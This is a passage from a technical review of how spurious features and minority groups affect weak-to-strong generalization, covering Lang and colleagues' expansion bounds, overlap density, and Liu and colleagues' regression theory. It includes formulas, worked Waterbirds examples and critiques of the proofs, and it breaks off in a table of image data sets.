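When the labels are true, every minority example is evidence against the spurious feature. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found that this evidence can work better when the minority is small. They trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 to say whether the sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number, and the "spurious ratio" was the share of training examples in which this gave the right answer. They counted a run as successful if the model at some point got all 2,048 test sequences right. The shortcut gave the wrong answer on every test sequence. The table shows the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

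| Model | Ratio 0.50 | Ratio 0.70 | Ratio 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two attention heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one attention head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two attention heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang explain the improvement in two-layer models by what they call shortcut saturation. Training adjusts a model in proportion to gradients, which are large for examples it gets wrong and close to zero for those it gets right with confidence. A model that has learned the shortcut is confidently right on 90% of the examples, so most of the remaining gradient comes from the other 10%. At a ratio of 0.90, the minority gradients were about 17 times as large as the majority ones in the model with two layers and two heads, and about 9 times as large in the smallest model. At 0.50 the two were about equal, and the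 larger model never learned the shortcut strongly. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer lets the model learn the true rule while the first still holds the shortcut.

The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, and the models and tasks are very simple. Under stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the largest model succeeded at a ratio of 0.90, but 15 of those later returned to the shortcut. The advantage of depth also reversed on a task that used the remainder after division by three, where a one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs and no two-layer model succeeded in more than 27%. Imbalance helped larger models in these experiments, whereas Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger models did worse on the worst group in Waterbirds. The evidence therefore doesn't support seeking out skewed data in general.

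Chou and Hoang used true labels in every run, and weak labels may remove the correction they describe. With true labels, 240 Waterbirds training images have labels that contradict the background, and all of them are evidence for classifying by the bird. If the earlier supervisor, which is right on 97% of the majority and 40% of the minority, labeled the same images, about 233 labels would contradict the background. Only 96 of those would be correct, and the other 137 would be mistakes on majority images. Once a student had learned to classify by the background, most of the examples still producing large gradients would push it toward wrong answers. The 144 mislabeled minority images would produce almost no gradient, because their labels agree with the background.

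The correction weakens gradually as the supervisor gets worse. If the supervisor were right on 80% of the minority, 192 of the 329 labels that contradict the background (58%) would be correct. If it used only the background, no label would contradict the background, so the spurious ratio of the weak labels would be 1 even though 5% of the images still belonged to the minority.

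## How labels spread to inputs the supervisor did not label

The calculations so far apply to a supervisor that labels all of the student's inputs, but in practice supervisors often leave some unlabeled. A rule that looks for certain words gives no label to a text without them, and developers who use a language model as the supervisor often keep only its most confident labels. A supervisor's coverage is the set of inputs it labels. A student trained only on covered inputs still has to answer on the rest, and its answers there depend on which covered inputs it treats as similar.

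A supervisor's labels often cover groups unevenly. A supervisor that uses both the bird and the background tends to be confident when they agree and unsure when they conflict. Discarding its unsure labels removes many of its mistakes but also much of the minority. Liu and colleagues instead use confidence as a remedy, selecting examples for retraining without group labels.

### Correcting labels and extending them

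In their 2024 theory, Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways a student can improve on its supervisor. In pseudolabel correction, the student is more accurate than the weak labels on the inputs the supervisor labeled (the covered inputs). In coverage expansion, it does well on uncovered inputs, which it never saw in training. Earlier theory did not explain coverage expansion. One bound counted every uncovered input as an error, and another, adapted to this setting, applied only if the supervisor covered at least two thirds of the inputs.

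Their running example is a set of film reviews. The supervisor is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. This rule labels 6% of reviews. Lang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on its labels. One used only word counts, and the other used SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The table shows accuracy on test reviews, with SentenceBERT results averaged over five runs.

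| Reviews | Share of reviews | Supervisor | Word-count student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, covered | 4% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, covered | 2% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, uncovered | 46% | abstains | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Positive, uncovered | 48% | abstains | 0.0% | 74.9% |
| All | 100% | | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The word-count student reproduced the rule and classified all other reviews as negative. The SentenceBERT student's weak labels covered only about one review in seventeen, but it got 81.8% of all reviews right, compared with 89.4% when trained on true labels.

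The two words are also a spurious feature. The supervisor uses nothing else, so the covered reviews it gets wrong are exactly those in which the word contradicts the reviewer's opinion, such as a complaint that a film was "an incredible burden". This minority makes up 10.5% of covered negative reviews. The student was wrong on only 4.5% of those reviews, so it must have corrected at least 57% of the minority. Among covered positive reviews, the minority is 32.9% and the student was wrong on 30.9%, so it may have corrected as little as 6% of the minority, though results varied by several points between runs. The student may therefore have copied much more of the supervisor's reliance on the words for positive reviews than for negative ones.

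### Neighborhoods and expansion

The theory defines a neighborhood for each input, which is the set of inputs that count as similar to it. This could be all images within some distance in the student's internal representation, or all fluent paraphrases of a text. A student is robust on an input if it gives the input and all its neighbors the same label. The main theorems require the student to be robust on most inputs, but Lang and colleagues extend them to students that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbors.

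Expansion measures how well two sets of inputs are connected through their neighborhoods. Take a set *B* of uncovered inputs and a set *A* of correctly labeled ones, all with the same true label. The pair satisfies (*c*, *q*)-expansion if every subset *U* that contains more than a fraction *q* of *B* has neighbors that make up more than *c* times that fraction of *A*:

P(neighbors of *U* | *A*) > *c* × P(*U* | *B*)

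For example, with *c* = 0.5, any 40% of the uncovered waterbirds must be near more than 20% of the correctly labeled ones. The condition is much easier to satisfy because it needs to hold only for sets of inputs that the student could get wrong together.

Suppose a robust student calls a group of uncovered waterbirds "landbird". Then it must also call their neighbors "landbird". If many of those neighbors have the correct weak label, the student disagrees with many of the labels it was trained to match. A student that fits the weak labels well therefore cannot make many such mistakes. In the simpler of two bounds for uncovered inputs, Lang and colleagues show that, for inputs with a given true label,

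error on uncovered inputs ≤ ν + max(*q*, *d* / (*c*(1 − α)))

Here ν is the share of uncovered inputs at which the student is not robust, *d* is the share of covered inputs on which it disagrees with the weak label, and α is the share of weak labels that are wrong. The theory assumes α is below one half. A tighter bound also requires that uncovered inputs have neighbors among the mislabeled inputs. A student that is right on an uncovered input should disagree with its mislabeled neighbors' labels, so the tighter bound does not count that part of *d* against the student.

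The bound for covered inputs has a similar form:

error on covered inputs ≤ 2αν / (1 − 2α) + *d* + α(1 − 1.5*c*)

Here ν refers to covered inputs, and *c* measures how well the correctly labeled inputs connect to the mislabeled ones. If the student is robust everywhere, the bound guarantees an improvement on the supervisor when *d* is less than 1.5*c*α. The student therefore has to follow the weak labels closely, but Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition fails if some student in the class can reproduce every weak label. A more flexible student may fit the labels better, which lowers *d*, but it may also fit the mistakes, which lowers *c*.

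Coverage also has a mixed effect. If the supervisor labels more inputs, each uncovered input is likely to have more labeled neighbors, but the additional labels may be less accurate. Lang and colleagues therefore do not give a formula for how the error changes with coverage.

### Testing the condition on reviews

To measure expansion on the film reviews, Lang and colleagues generated neighbors with no weak label, using a paraphrasing model that they barred from using "incredible" or "horrible". They then had GPT-4 rewrite a sentence of the paraphrase to include the opposite of the original review's word, which gave a neighbor with the opposite weak label. For example, "an incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". They used a classifier trained on true labels to discard paraphrases that seemed to have changed the reviewer's opinion.

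Finding the set that expands least is impractical, so they trained the student five times on different samples and used the lowest expansion they measured. For covered negative reviews, expansion was 0.85 and the bound on the student's error was 5%, well below the supervisor's 11%. The student's highest error in the five runs was 4%. For covered positive reviews, expansion was 0.50 and the bound was 37%, above the supervisor's 33%, so the theory did not predict any correction. The student's highest error was 35%.

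On uncovered reviews, the tighter bound guaranteed at most 37% error for negative reviews and 33% for positive ones. The worst observed errors were 16% and 29%. With the same measurements and *q* set to zero, the simpler bound would give 84% and 58%, both worse than guessing. At least in this example, a useful guarantee requires the additional structure that the tighter bound assumes.

These results support the theory, but they come from one rule and one set of reviews. The lowest expansion over five runs may also be higher than the true minimum, which would make the bounds look better than they are. More importantly for spurious features, Lang and colleagues left out ν, the share of inputs at which the student is not robust. A student that relies on a word would often change its answer when a paraphrase removes that word, which would raise ν.

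### When the minority has no labels

Suppose the supervisor labels only Waterbirds images in which the bird matches the background. All its labels are correct, and it abstains on the 56 waterbirds on land. The student's predictions for those 56 images depend on which images are near them in its representation.

The representation determines how a robust student that fits the weak labels classifies a gull on a lawn. If the representation groups images by bird, the gull is near gulls at sea, which have the weak label "waterbird", so the student must call it a waterbird too. If the representation groups images by background, the gull is near sparrows and other landbirds on land, which have the weak label "landbird", so the student will call it a landbird, even though the student is just as robust and fits the labels just as well. The wrong label spreads by the same mechanism as the right one,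 and the student gets the whole group of waterbirds on land wrong without having seen a wrong label.

The theorem does not give a false guarantee in the second case, because expansion counts only correctly labeled inputs with the same true label. The gull on the lawn has no such neighbors, so *c* is zero for the group. But the failure may not show up when all waterbirds are considered together. If the supervisor also abstains on 504 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, the 56 on land are exactly 10% of the 560 uncovered waterbirds.

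When *q* is 0.1, the condition requires expansion only of sets with more than 56 images, and every such set includes at least one waterbird on water. If all the images of waterbirds on water are near each other, that one image connects the set to every labeled waterbird, so the condition holds with *c* close to 1. If the student fits every weak label and is robust everywhere, the bound on its error is 10%. The student that groups by background has exactly that error, because it is right on all 504 waterbirds on water and wrong on all 56 on land.

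The same can happen when the supervisor labels everything. The earlier supervisor is right on 97% of the majority and 40% of the minority, so it mislabels 5.9% of all waterbirds, well below the theory's limit of one half. The student that groups by background is wrong only on waterbirds on land, so its error over all waterbirds is 5.0%. About half of the supervisor's mistakes are on water, which is enough for an expansion of 0.48, and a tighter form of the covered bound then limits the student's error to 5.2%. As the theorem guarantees, the student improves on its supervisor overall, but it does worse on the minority.

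To get a guarantee for the minority, one would have to measure expansion from that group alone. Lang and colleagues allow the data to be divided more finely than by true label, but if the covered data are divided in the same way there may be no labeled waterbirds on land to compare with. The proof of the simpler bound needs only that the two sets have the same true label, so one can compare the uncovered waterbirds on land with all covered waterbirds:

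error on uncovered minority ≤ ν_min + max(*q*, *d* / (*c*_min(1 − α)))

The important quantity is *c*_min, the expansion from uncovered minority inputs to correctly labeled inputs with the same true label. Suppose the student disagrees with 2% of the weak labels for waterbirds, the labels are all correct, *q* is zero and the student is robust. If *c*_min is 0.5, the error on the minority is at most 4%. If it is 0.05, the bound is 40%, and if it is 0.02 or less, there is no guarantee. Developers would also have to measure ν_min, the share of minority inputs at which the student is not robust. Both measurements require some minority examples with true labels, which developers tend to lack.

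### Overlap density

Expansion describes whether labels can spread, but not what kind of data helps them spread. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose a simpler property of the data called overlap density. It is the share of inputs that contain both an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use.

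The weak labels are mostly accurate on inputs with the easy pattern and close to guesses on inputs with only the hard one. The student learns nothing about the hard pattern from inputs with only the easy one. From overlapping inputs, which have both patterns, it can learn to associate the label with the hard pattern, and then use that pattern where the easy one is missing. How well it learns the hard pattern depends on the number of overlapping inputs, not on the size of the data set. Shin and colleagues prove a version of this by applying the theory of Lang and colleagues to expansion between overlapping inputs and mislabeled inputs that have only the hard pattern.

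Overlapping inputs contain both an easy and a hard pattern. In a simulation that added them five at a time, most of the student's gain was on inputs with only the hard pattern. Adding inputs with only one of the two patterns produced no gain. Some inputs thought to be overlapping may contain only the easy pattern. When such inputs made up 30% or more of the training set, the student relied too much on the easy pattern and its accuracy fell considerably.

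The theory works differently when the easy pattern is a spurious feature. In Waterbirds, the easy pattern could be the background and the hard pattern the bird. The overlapping inputs, where the background gives the right answer and the bird is visible, then all come from the majority groups. Both patterns fit the weak labels perfectly on these images, so the labels don't favor learning the bird over the background.

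The minority also differs from inputs that have only the hard pattern. In the simulation, those inputs lack the easy pattern, so the supervisor guesses. In an image of a gull on a lawn, the background is present but indicates the wrong label. Shin and colleagues assume that the supervisor's error rate is at most one half even on the hardest inputs, but a supervisor that uses only the background mislabels the whole minority.

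In their simulated data, the best linear classifier for correctly labeled overlapping inputs weights each pattern by its strength, measured as the distance of the average input from zero. Let *e* be the strength of the easy pattern and *h* that of the hard one. On an input where the easy pattern is reversed, the average score for the right answer is proportional to *h*² − *e*². If the two patterns are equally strong, they cancel and the student is right only half the time. If the easy pattern is stronger, as the background might be in bird photos, the student is wrong on most of the minority. It could still do well on birds photographed against a plain sky, where the background gives no clue. A high overlap density can therefore produce a large average gain without helping the inputs that contradict the shortcut.

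### Choosing data by overlap

Since nobody labels inputs as overlapping, Shin and colleagues estimate which ones are. They first set aside the inputs on which the supervisor has low confidence, because these probably have only the hard pattern. Using a network's internal representation, they then compare each remaining input with the ones they set aside and count it as overlapping if it closely resembles one of them. An algorithm sets the cutoffs for confidence and resemblance by looking for a sudden change in the sorted scores.

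The method can also choose between sources of unlabeled data. In each round, it samples from the source with the highest value of

estimated overlap density + √(2 ln *T* / *n*)

where *T* is the total number of rounds and *n* is the number of times it has already used that source. The second term favors sources that it has rarely tried. With 25 rounds and two sources whose densities are 0.9 and 0.1, the formula assigns 21 rounds to the better source and 4 to the other, if the estimates are accurate.

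Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language data sets, with a model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 8 billion. The number of overlapping examples they detected ranged from 663 of 5,000 in a set of paraphrase questions to 3,850 of 5,000 in a set of Amazon reviews. They then trained students on samples of fixed size with different proportions of overlapping examples. The students' accuracy generally rose with that proportion. In some cases it almost reached the strong ceiling, but in others it stayed below the supervisor's. They found a similar pattern on nine data sets where the supervisor was a combination of simple rules.

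However, the experiment changes the accuracy of the labels along with the overlap. The non-overlapping examples include all those on which the supervisor had low confidence. In HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a scene continues, these low-confidence examples made up about 86% of the non-overlapping ones. Students trained on more overlap therefore probably also had more accurate labels, which may explain some of the improvement. The simulation is better evidence for the mechanism, because adding correctly labeled inputs with only the easy pattern did not help there.

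The selection method produced better students than random sampling on the Amazon reviews and a set of questions about dialogues. This was a favorable test, since the researchers had used the same detection method to divide each data set into a source with 90% overlap and one with 10%. They do not expect an improvement when overlapping examples are rare or hard to detect.

None of these tests separated majority from minority, and the method could easily select against the minority. Suppose one source has photographs from a coastal reserve and the other has photographs of gulls in city parks. A supervisor that uses both bird and background would be unsure about many of the park gulls, so the method would treat them as having only the hard pattern and take most of its data from the reserve. A supervisor that uses only the background would be confident and wrong about the same gulls, so they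 would pass the confidence check. The method could then count them as overlapping and add their wrong labels to the training set.

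## When the labeled and unlabeled data contain different shares of the minority

Developers usually collect the supervisor's labeled data and the student's unlabeled data separately, so the two sets can contain different shares of the minority. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, the student typically gains most when the shares are about equal, even if both are small. Adding minority examples only to the unlabeled set can therefore make the student worse. Liu and colleagues derive this from formulas for a simplified model, and some of their conclusions depend on assumptions that do not hold for a data set like Waterbirds.

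In the lecture slides *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lei distinguishes two explanations for a student's gain: the student has knowledge that the supervisor lacks, or it uses the same knowledge more efficiently and so needs fewer examples. Lei gives the neighborhood theory of Lang and colleagues as an example of new knowledge. The theory of Liu and colleagues is about efficiency, because in it both models could learn the task perfectly from enough data.

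### Core features, group features and the two models

The label *y* in this theory is a number, not a category. Each input has *d_z* core features, together called *z*, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The true answer is a weighted sum of the core features, with fixed weights β*. The label is the true answer plus random noise with variance σ_y².

Each input also has a short list of *p* group features, written ξ. These average zero in the majority group and μ_ξ in the minority group, with variance σ_ξ² within each group. The minority share is between 0 and 1/2 in both training sets.

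In the example of cows in pastures and camels in deserts, the core features describe the animal and the group features describe whether the setting is typical for it. Together they determine the background, since a cow in an atypical setting is in a desert. Products of core and group features therefore represent the background, which has no separate feature.

Both models can use the core features and the product of each core feature with a few measurements of the group features. The supervisor has *p_T* − 1 such measurements (T stands for "teacher") and the student has *p_S* − 1, where *p_S* is no larger than *p_T*. For each core feature, the supervisor therefore learns *p_T* weights, made up of a base weight and one correction for each group measurement. The true rule has base weights β* and no corrections, so both models can represent it exactly, but the student has fewer corrections to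 estimate incorrectly when *p_S* < *p_T*.

Three more symbols describe how the models see the groups:

- **μ_T** is the difference between the group averages in the supervisor's measurements, and ‖μ_T‖² is its squared length. A large value means that the supervisor's features separate the groups clearly.
- **μ_S** is the same difference in the student's measurements.
- **Ξ** is a table of the overlaps between the supervisor's measurements and the student's. If Ξ = 0, the two models measure unrelated aspects of the setting. More overlap generally means a smaller gain.

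### Two regressions and a limit

The supervisor learns from *n* labeled examples with minority share η_ℓ by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the labels. It then labels *N* new inputs with minority share η_u, and the student chooses the weights whose outputs best match those labels. Liu and colleagues call both regressions "ridgeless" because neither penalizes large weights. Both have more examples than weights (*n* > *p_T* × *d_z* and *N* > *p_S* × *d_z*).

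Liu and colleagues measure error as excess risk, the average squared difference between a model's prediction and the noise-free true answer. As before, η_t is the minority share of the test data.

The formulas describe a limit in which *d_z*, *n* and *N* all grow, while *d_z*/*n* approaches a fixed value γ_z and *d_z*/*N* approaches a fixed value ν_z. With 1,000 core features, 10,000 labeled examples and 100,000 unlabeled ones, γ_z would be 0.1 and ν_z would be 0.01. The numbers of group measurements stay fixed. In the limit, each model's error approaches a single value that doesn't depend on which examples were sampled.

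### The supervisor's error

Theorem 1 gives the supervisor's excess risk:

supervisor's risk → σ_y²γ_z × [ *p_T* + (η_t − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ² ]

The factor σ_y²γ_z is the label noise multiplied by the number of core features per labeled example. It is the error that noise causes for each weight the model learns per core feature, and the supervisor learns *p_T* weights per core feature. The second term is the additional error from testing on a different mixture of groups.

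This second term works like the uncertainty of a line fitted to noisy points, where the expected squared error grows with the squared distance from the center of the points. In the supervisor's group measurements, the labeled data are centered at η_ℓμ_T and the test data at η_tμ_T.

The penalty term is zero whenever the test data have the same minority share as the labeled data, however skewed both are. For a supervisor trained with a 5% minority and tested only on the minority, it is 0.95², or about 0.90, times ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ².

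### The student's error

Theorem 2 gives the student's excess risk:

student's risk → σ_y²γ_z × [ *p*_{T∧S} + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖² / σ_ξ² + *E* ]

The first term, *p*_{T∧S}, is 1 plus the sum of the squared entries of Ξ. It measures how much of the supervisor's random error the student can reproduce. If the measurements do not overlap, this term equals 1, because the student inherits only the errors in the base weights.

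The second term combines two mismatches. One, (η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T, is between the data the supervisor learned from and the data it labeled. The other is between the data the student learned from and the test data, and it counts only to the extent that the two models' measurements overlap.

The last term is the error from having limited unlabeled data:

*E* = ν_z (*p_T* − *p*_{T∧S}) × [ *p_S* + (η_t − η_u)² ‖μ_S‖² / σ_ξ² ]

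The supervisor's errors that the student cannot represent act like random noise in the labels, so they average out with more unlabeled data. If the groups do not differ, or all three shares are equal, Theorem 2 reduces to an earlier result in *Discrepancies are Virtue*. In that result too, the student inherits the supervisor's random error in the features they share, and the rest of that error is proportional to the student's number of features divided by *N*.

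With no overlap and plenty of unlabeled data, only this remains:

student's risk → σ_y²γ_z × [ 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ² ]

The fitted line also explains this result. A student without access to the supervisor's group measurements learns the supervisor's average answer over the unlabeled data, which is the height of the line at the center of that data. The line is most reliable at the center of the labeled data, so the student does best when the two centers coincide, at η_u = η_ℓ. The student's error does not depend on the test share η_t, so it is the same in both groups.

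### Two examples

The examples below use σ_ξ² = 1, *p_T* = 2 and Ξ = 0, with abundant unlabeled data. All errors are in units of σ_y²γ_z. In the first example, ‖μ_T‖² is 20 and the test data are balanced. In the second, ‖μ_T‖² is 10 and the test data contain only the minority.

| Example | η_ℓ | η_u | η_t | Supervisor | Student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, equal shares | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | +1.2 |
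| First, unequal shares | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Second, equal shares | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | +9.1 |
| Second, unequal shares | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.1 | 2.6 | +7.5 |

In the first example, the supervisor's error is 2 + 0.1² × 20 = 2.2, and with equal shares the student's error is less than half of that. If only 10% of the unlabeled data belongs to the minority, the student's error rises to 1 + 0.3² × 20 = 2.8, which is worse than the supervisor's. More unlabeled data would not help. Liu and colleagues show that, with these shares, the student does worse than its supervisor whenever ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² is above 12.5 × (*p_T* − 1), which is 12.5 here.

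The second example resembles a common plan, in which developers balance the unlabeled set to compensate for a supervisor trained on skewed data. Balancing raises the student's error from 1.0 to 2.6. The student is still far more accurate than the supervisor on the minority, where the supervisor is very inaccurate, but it is less accurate on the majority, where the supervisor's error is 2.1.

### When equal shares guarantee a gain

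Liu and colleagues conclude that a gain always appears when the shares are equal and there is enough unlabeled data. Their argument requires that ‖Ξμ_S‖ is no larger than ‖μ_T‖. This always holds when Ξ = 0, but their definitions also allow cases where it fails.

Suppose the groups differ along one direction, and the supervisor's only measurement is orthogonal to it, so μ_T = 0. The student's only measurement is at 45 degrees to both. If ‖μ_ξ‖² = 10, σ_ξ² = 1 and both shares are 0.1, the supervisor's error on the minority is 2.0 and the student's is about 3.5. The student's error is larger because it uses its own measurement in place of the supervisor's, and its measurement shifts between groups while the supervisor's does not. Such a student is more sensitive to the groups than its supervisor, the reverse of the situation Liu and colleagues have in mind.

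When the shares differ and there is little overlap, the gain falls with the square of the difference. A difference of 0.3 therefore reduces the gain nine times as much as a difference of 0.1, regardless of which set has more of the minority. In a separate study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its supervisors when the data distribution changed.

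### The best share for the unlabeled data

With abundant unlabeled data, the share that maximizes the gain is

η_u* = [ η_ℓ‖μ_T‖² − (η_t + η_ℓ) μ_T·Ξμ_S + η_t‖Ξμ_S‖² ] / ‖μ_T − Ξμ_S‖²

where the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The formula is easier to read when rearranged:

η_u* = η_ℓ + (η_t − η_ℓ) × [ Ξμ_S·(Ξμ_S − μ_T) ] / ‖μ_T − Ξμ_S‖²

The best share is η_ℓ plus some multiple of the test share minus η_ℓ. The multiple is close to zero if Ξμ_S is short compared with μ_T, which happens when the models' measurements hardly overlap or when the student's measurements hardly separate the groups. If the labeled and test data have the same minority share, the best share is exactly η_ℓ.

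Otherwise the best share can move in either direction. Suppose η_ℓ = 0.1 and the test is balanced. If Ξμ_S is perpendicular to μ_T and has half the squared length of μ_T, the multiple is one third and the best share rises to about 0.23. If Ξμ_S instead points the same way as μ_T and is half as long, the multiple is −1. The formula then gives −0.3, so the best feasible choice is an unlabeled set with no minority examples. To use the formula, developers would need to know how both models represent the groups, which they usually don't.

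### Checks on simulated data

Liu and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated normally distributed data with 2,048 core features. They varied the minority share of the unlabeled data from 0 to 0.5, using labeled data with a minority share of 0.1 or 0.5 and either balanced or minority-only tests. The student's measurements barely separated the groups (‖μ_S‖² = 0.1, compared with 10 for the supervisor). The simulated gains followed the theoretical curves, and in all four combinations the best minority share for the unlabeled data matched that of the labeled data. Gains were smaller with fewer unlabeled examples, which ranged from about 410,000 (ν_z = 0.005) down to 51,200 (ν_z = 0.04).

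They then made the student's measurements separate the groups more clearly, with a labeled share of 0.1, a balanced test and ν_z = 0.04. The best unlabeled share moved away from 0.1:

| ‖μ_S‖² | Best η_u |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.34 |

The formula for abundant unlabeled data cannot account for the last value. When ‖Ξμ_S‖ is no larger than ‖μ_T‖, as it was here, the best share under that formula is never more than halfway from η_ℓ to η_t, and the halfway point here is 0.30. Some of the shift must come from the term *E*, which is smallest when the unlabeled data resemble the test data. A developer with limited unlabeled data therefore has another reason to move toward the test share.

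The choice of minority share mattered only moderately in these simulations. The gain stayed roughly between 0.5 and 0.63 across all the curves in the second experiment. The simulations support the predicted best shares, but they do not demonstrate the predicted failure, because the student beat its supervisor in every simulated setting.

### Two groups or one shifted population

The theorems do not quite match the data that Liu and colleagues define. In their definition, each input belongs to one of two groups, and a fraction η of the inputs belongs to the minority. The average square of the group measurements should therefore contain the term η‖μ_T‖², but the proofs use η²‖μ_T‖². That term would be correct if the inputs formed a single population whose center had moved a fraction η of the way toward the minority.

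In the first example, the formula gives the supervisor's error as 5.2 on the majority and 9.2 on the minority. On a test set split evenly between the two, the error must be the average, 7.2, but the formula gives 2.2.

The calculation changes for a true mixture because labeled data from two separate groups are more spread out than data from one population, and more widely spread points determine the slope of a fitted line more precisely. In the first example, the variance of the supervisor's measurement is 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 20, or 5.8, instead of 1, so the penalty for being away from the center is smaller by a factor of 5.8. The table below compares the two versions, assuming that the student's own measurements do not distinguish the groups.

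| | Supervisor | Student, equal shares | Student, unequal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, published formulas | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| First example, two-group mixture | 2.07 | 1.0 | 1.31 |
| Second example, published formulas | 10.1 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Second example, two-group mixture | 5.79 | 1.0 | 1.84 |

The error is still lowest when the shares are equal, and it still grows with the square of their difference. But the student in the first example no longer does worse than its supervisor, and no mismatch could make such a student do worse on a balanced test. Its error is at most a weighted average of the supervisor's errors in the two groups, with weight η_u on the minority. The supervisor does at least as well on the majority as on the minority, because it was trained on at least as many majority examples. Since η_u is at most one half, this average is at most the supervisor's error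 on a balanced test.

The student can still do worse than the supervisor on the majority. In the second example, the student trained on balanced data has an error of 1.84 on the majority, compared with 1.58 for the supervisor. Students whose measurements distinguish the groups would need a separate calculation. The prediction that equal shares are best is currently better supported than the prediction that unequal shares can eliminate the gain on a balanced test.

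The simulations cannot settle this question if the researchers also drew the simulated inputs from a single shifted population, because the results would match the formulas either way.

The proofs also make a second, less important approximation: they discard the chance correlations between different core features in the sample. Each correlation is tiny, but their number grows with the square of *d_z*, so their combined effect does not vanish in the limit. For ordinary regression with *d* normally distributed features and *n* examples, the exact error is σ_y²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1), whereas this approximation gives σ_y²*d*/*n*. The exact error is about 11% larger when *n* is ten times *d*, and twice as large when *n* is twice *d*. The formulas are therefore accurate only when there are many labeled examples per weight. The supervisor's error appears in both theorems, so the approximation probably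 affects the sizes of the errors more than the comparison between the two models.

### Errors from scarce data

A more important limitation for studying spurious features is that the model's group features are independent of the label, so knowing whether a setting is typical does not help predict it. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the background alone gives the right answer for most training images. The products that represent the background in the model correlate with the label, but only because they contain the core features. Once a trained model can use the core features directly, the products give it no further information about the label.

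As a result, the supervisor never acquires a lasting preference for the shortcut. By Lemma 1, a supervisor with unlimited labeled data learns the true rule exactly, whatever the minority share η_ℓ. A student trained on unlimited data labeled by that supervisor also learns the true rule. Every term in both theorems is multiplied by σ_y²γ_z, so all errors shrink to zero as labeled examples accumulate. If the labels had no noise, the errors would be zero from the start.

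The supervisor in the model also has no bias toward the answer the background suggests. Its mistakes come from noise in the particular labels it saw, so another labeled set would produce different ones. Averaged over many labeled sets, its predictions are exactly right in both groups, though less reliable in the minority, where it has seen fewer examples. By contrast, a Waterbirds network that classifies gulls on lawns as landbirds makes the same mistake repeatedly.

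Scarce and noisy data still cause errors on minority groups. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports an experiment with a simple classifier on artificial data that contained a strong spurious feature. When the training labels were correct, the classifier was almost perfect on the minority in the test set. Minority accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added label noise, and more data reduced the drop. One interpretation they offer is that noise reduces the number of minority examples the model can effectively learn from.

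But weak-to-strong training is often meant for supervisors whose errors persist, and several conclusions of the theory do not carry over to them:

- **Matching the two shares.** For a supervisor that goes partly by the background, the best unlabeled share depends on how often it is right about the minority, and η_ℓ matters only through its effect on that accuracy.
- **Collecting more labels.** In the theory, ten times as many labeled examples cut all errors to about a tenth. A supervisor that cannot represent the core features well, or that settles on the shortcut early in training, might improve very little.
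- **Equal accuracy in both groups.** The theory predicts this for a student with no overlap and abundant unlabeled data. A student that learned from consistently wrong minority labels could still do much worse on the minority.

The two kinds of error can also produce the same pattern in experiments. Suppose a supervisor trained on skewed data labels sets with more and more minority images, and the student's gain falls. In the theory, the growing mismatch between the shares causes the fall, but a lasting preference for the background could equally cause it, because the supervisor tends to mislabel the added images. Liu and colleagues found such a fall in their image experiments, but this alone does not show that the mechanism in their theory caused it. Researchers could separate the explanations by training supervisors on ever larger labeled sets with the same minority share. If the minority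 errors persisted, scarce data could not be the cause.

### Linear models with fixed features

Both models in the theory have fixed pretrained features and learn only how to weight them. This is a reasonable approximation when fine-tuning changes a network very little. *Discrepancies are Virtue* notes that a model in this regime learns few new features, so the pretrained ones must already be good enough for the task. The theory doesn't cover a student that gets better at detecting backgrounds or birds during fine-tuning.

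The theory also leaves out the length of training. Each regression goes straight to its best fit, so the student never passes through a period when it has learned the true rule but not yet the supervisor's mistakes. Liu and colleagues argue that this omission does no harm in their setting, where all the useful features lie in a few dimensions. If some were spread thinly over many other dimensions, the student would need early stopping or a penalty on large weights to avoid fitting the supervisor's noise. They leave the dynamics of training to future work. In their image experiments, they matched the theory's conditions by freezing the pretrained networks and training only the final classification layer.

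## Experiments on whether students copy, amplify or drop the spurious feature

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on both simulated data and photographs. Their experiment is the most direct one on spurious features in weak-to-strong training, because they set the minority shares and tested the students on balanced images. Other researchers have studied supervisors that label unfamiliar data, and language models that learn from an unfair supervisor's labels. Those studies provide only indirect evidence about minority groups, because they report other measures.

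### Four image sets and five pretrained networks

Liu and colleagues used four image sets. The minority share below is the one in each original training set.

| Image set | Label | Spurious feature | Minority share | Skewed training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 5% | 4,795 | 1,804 |
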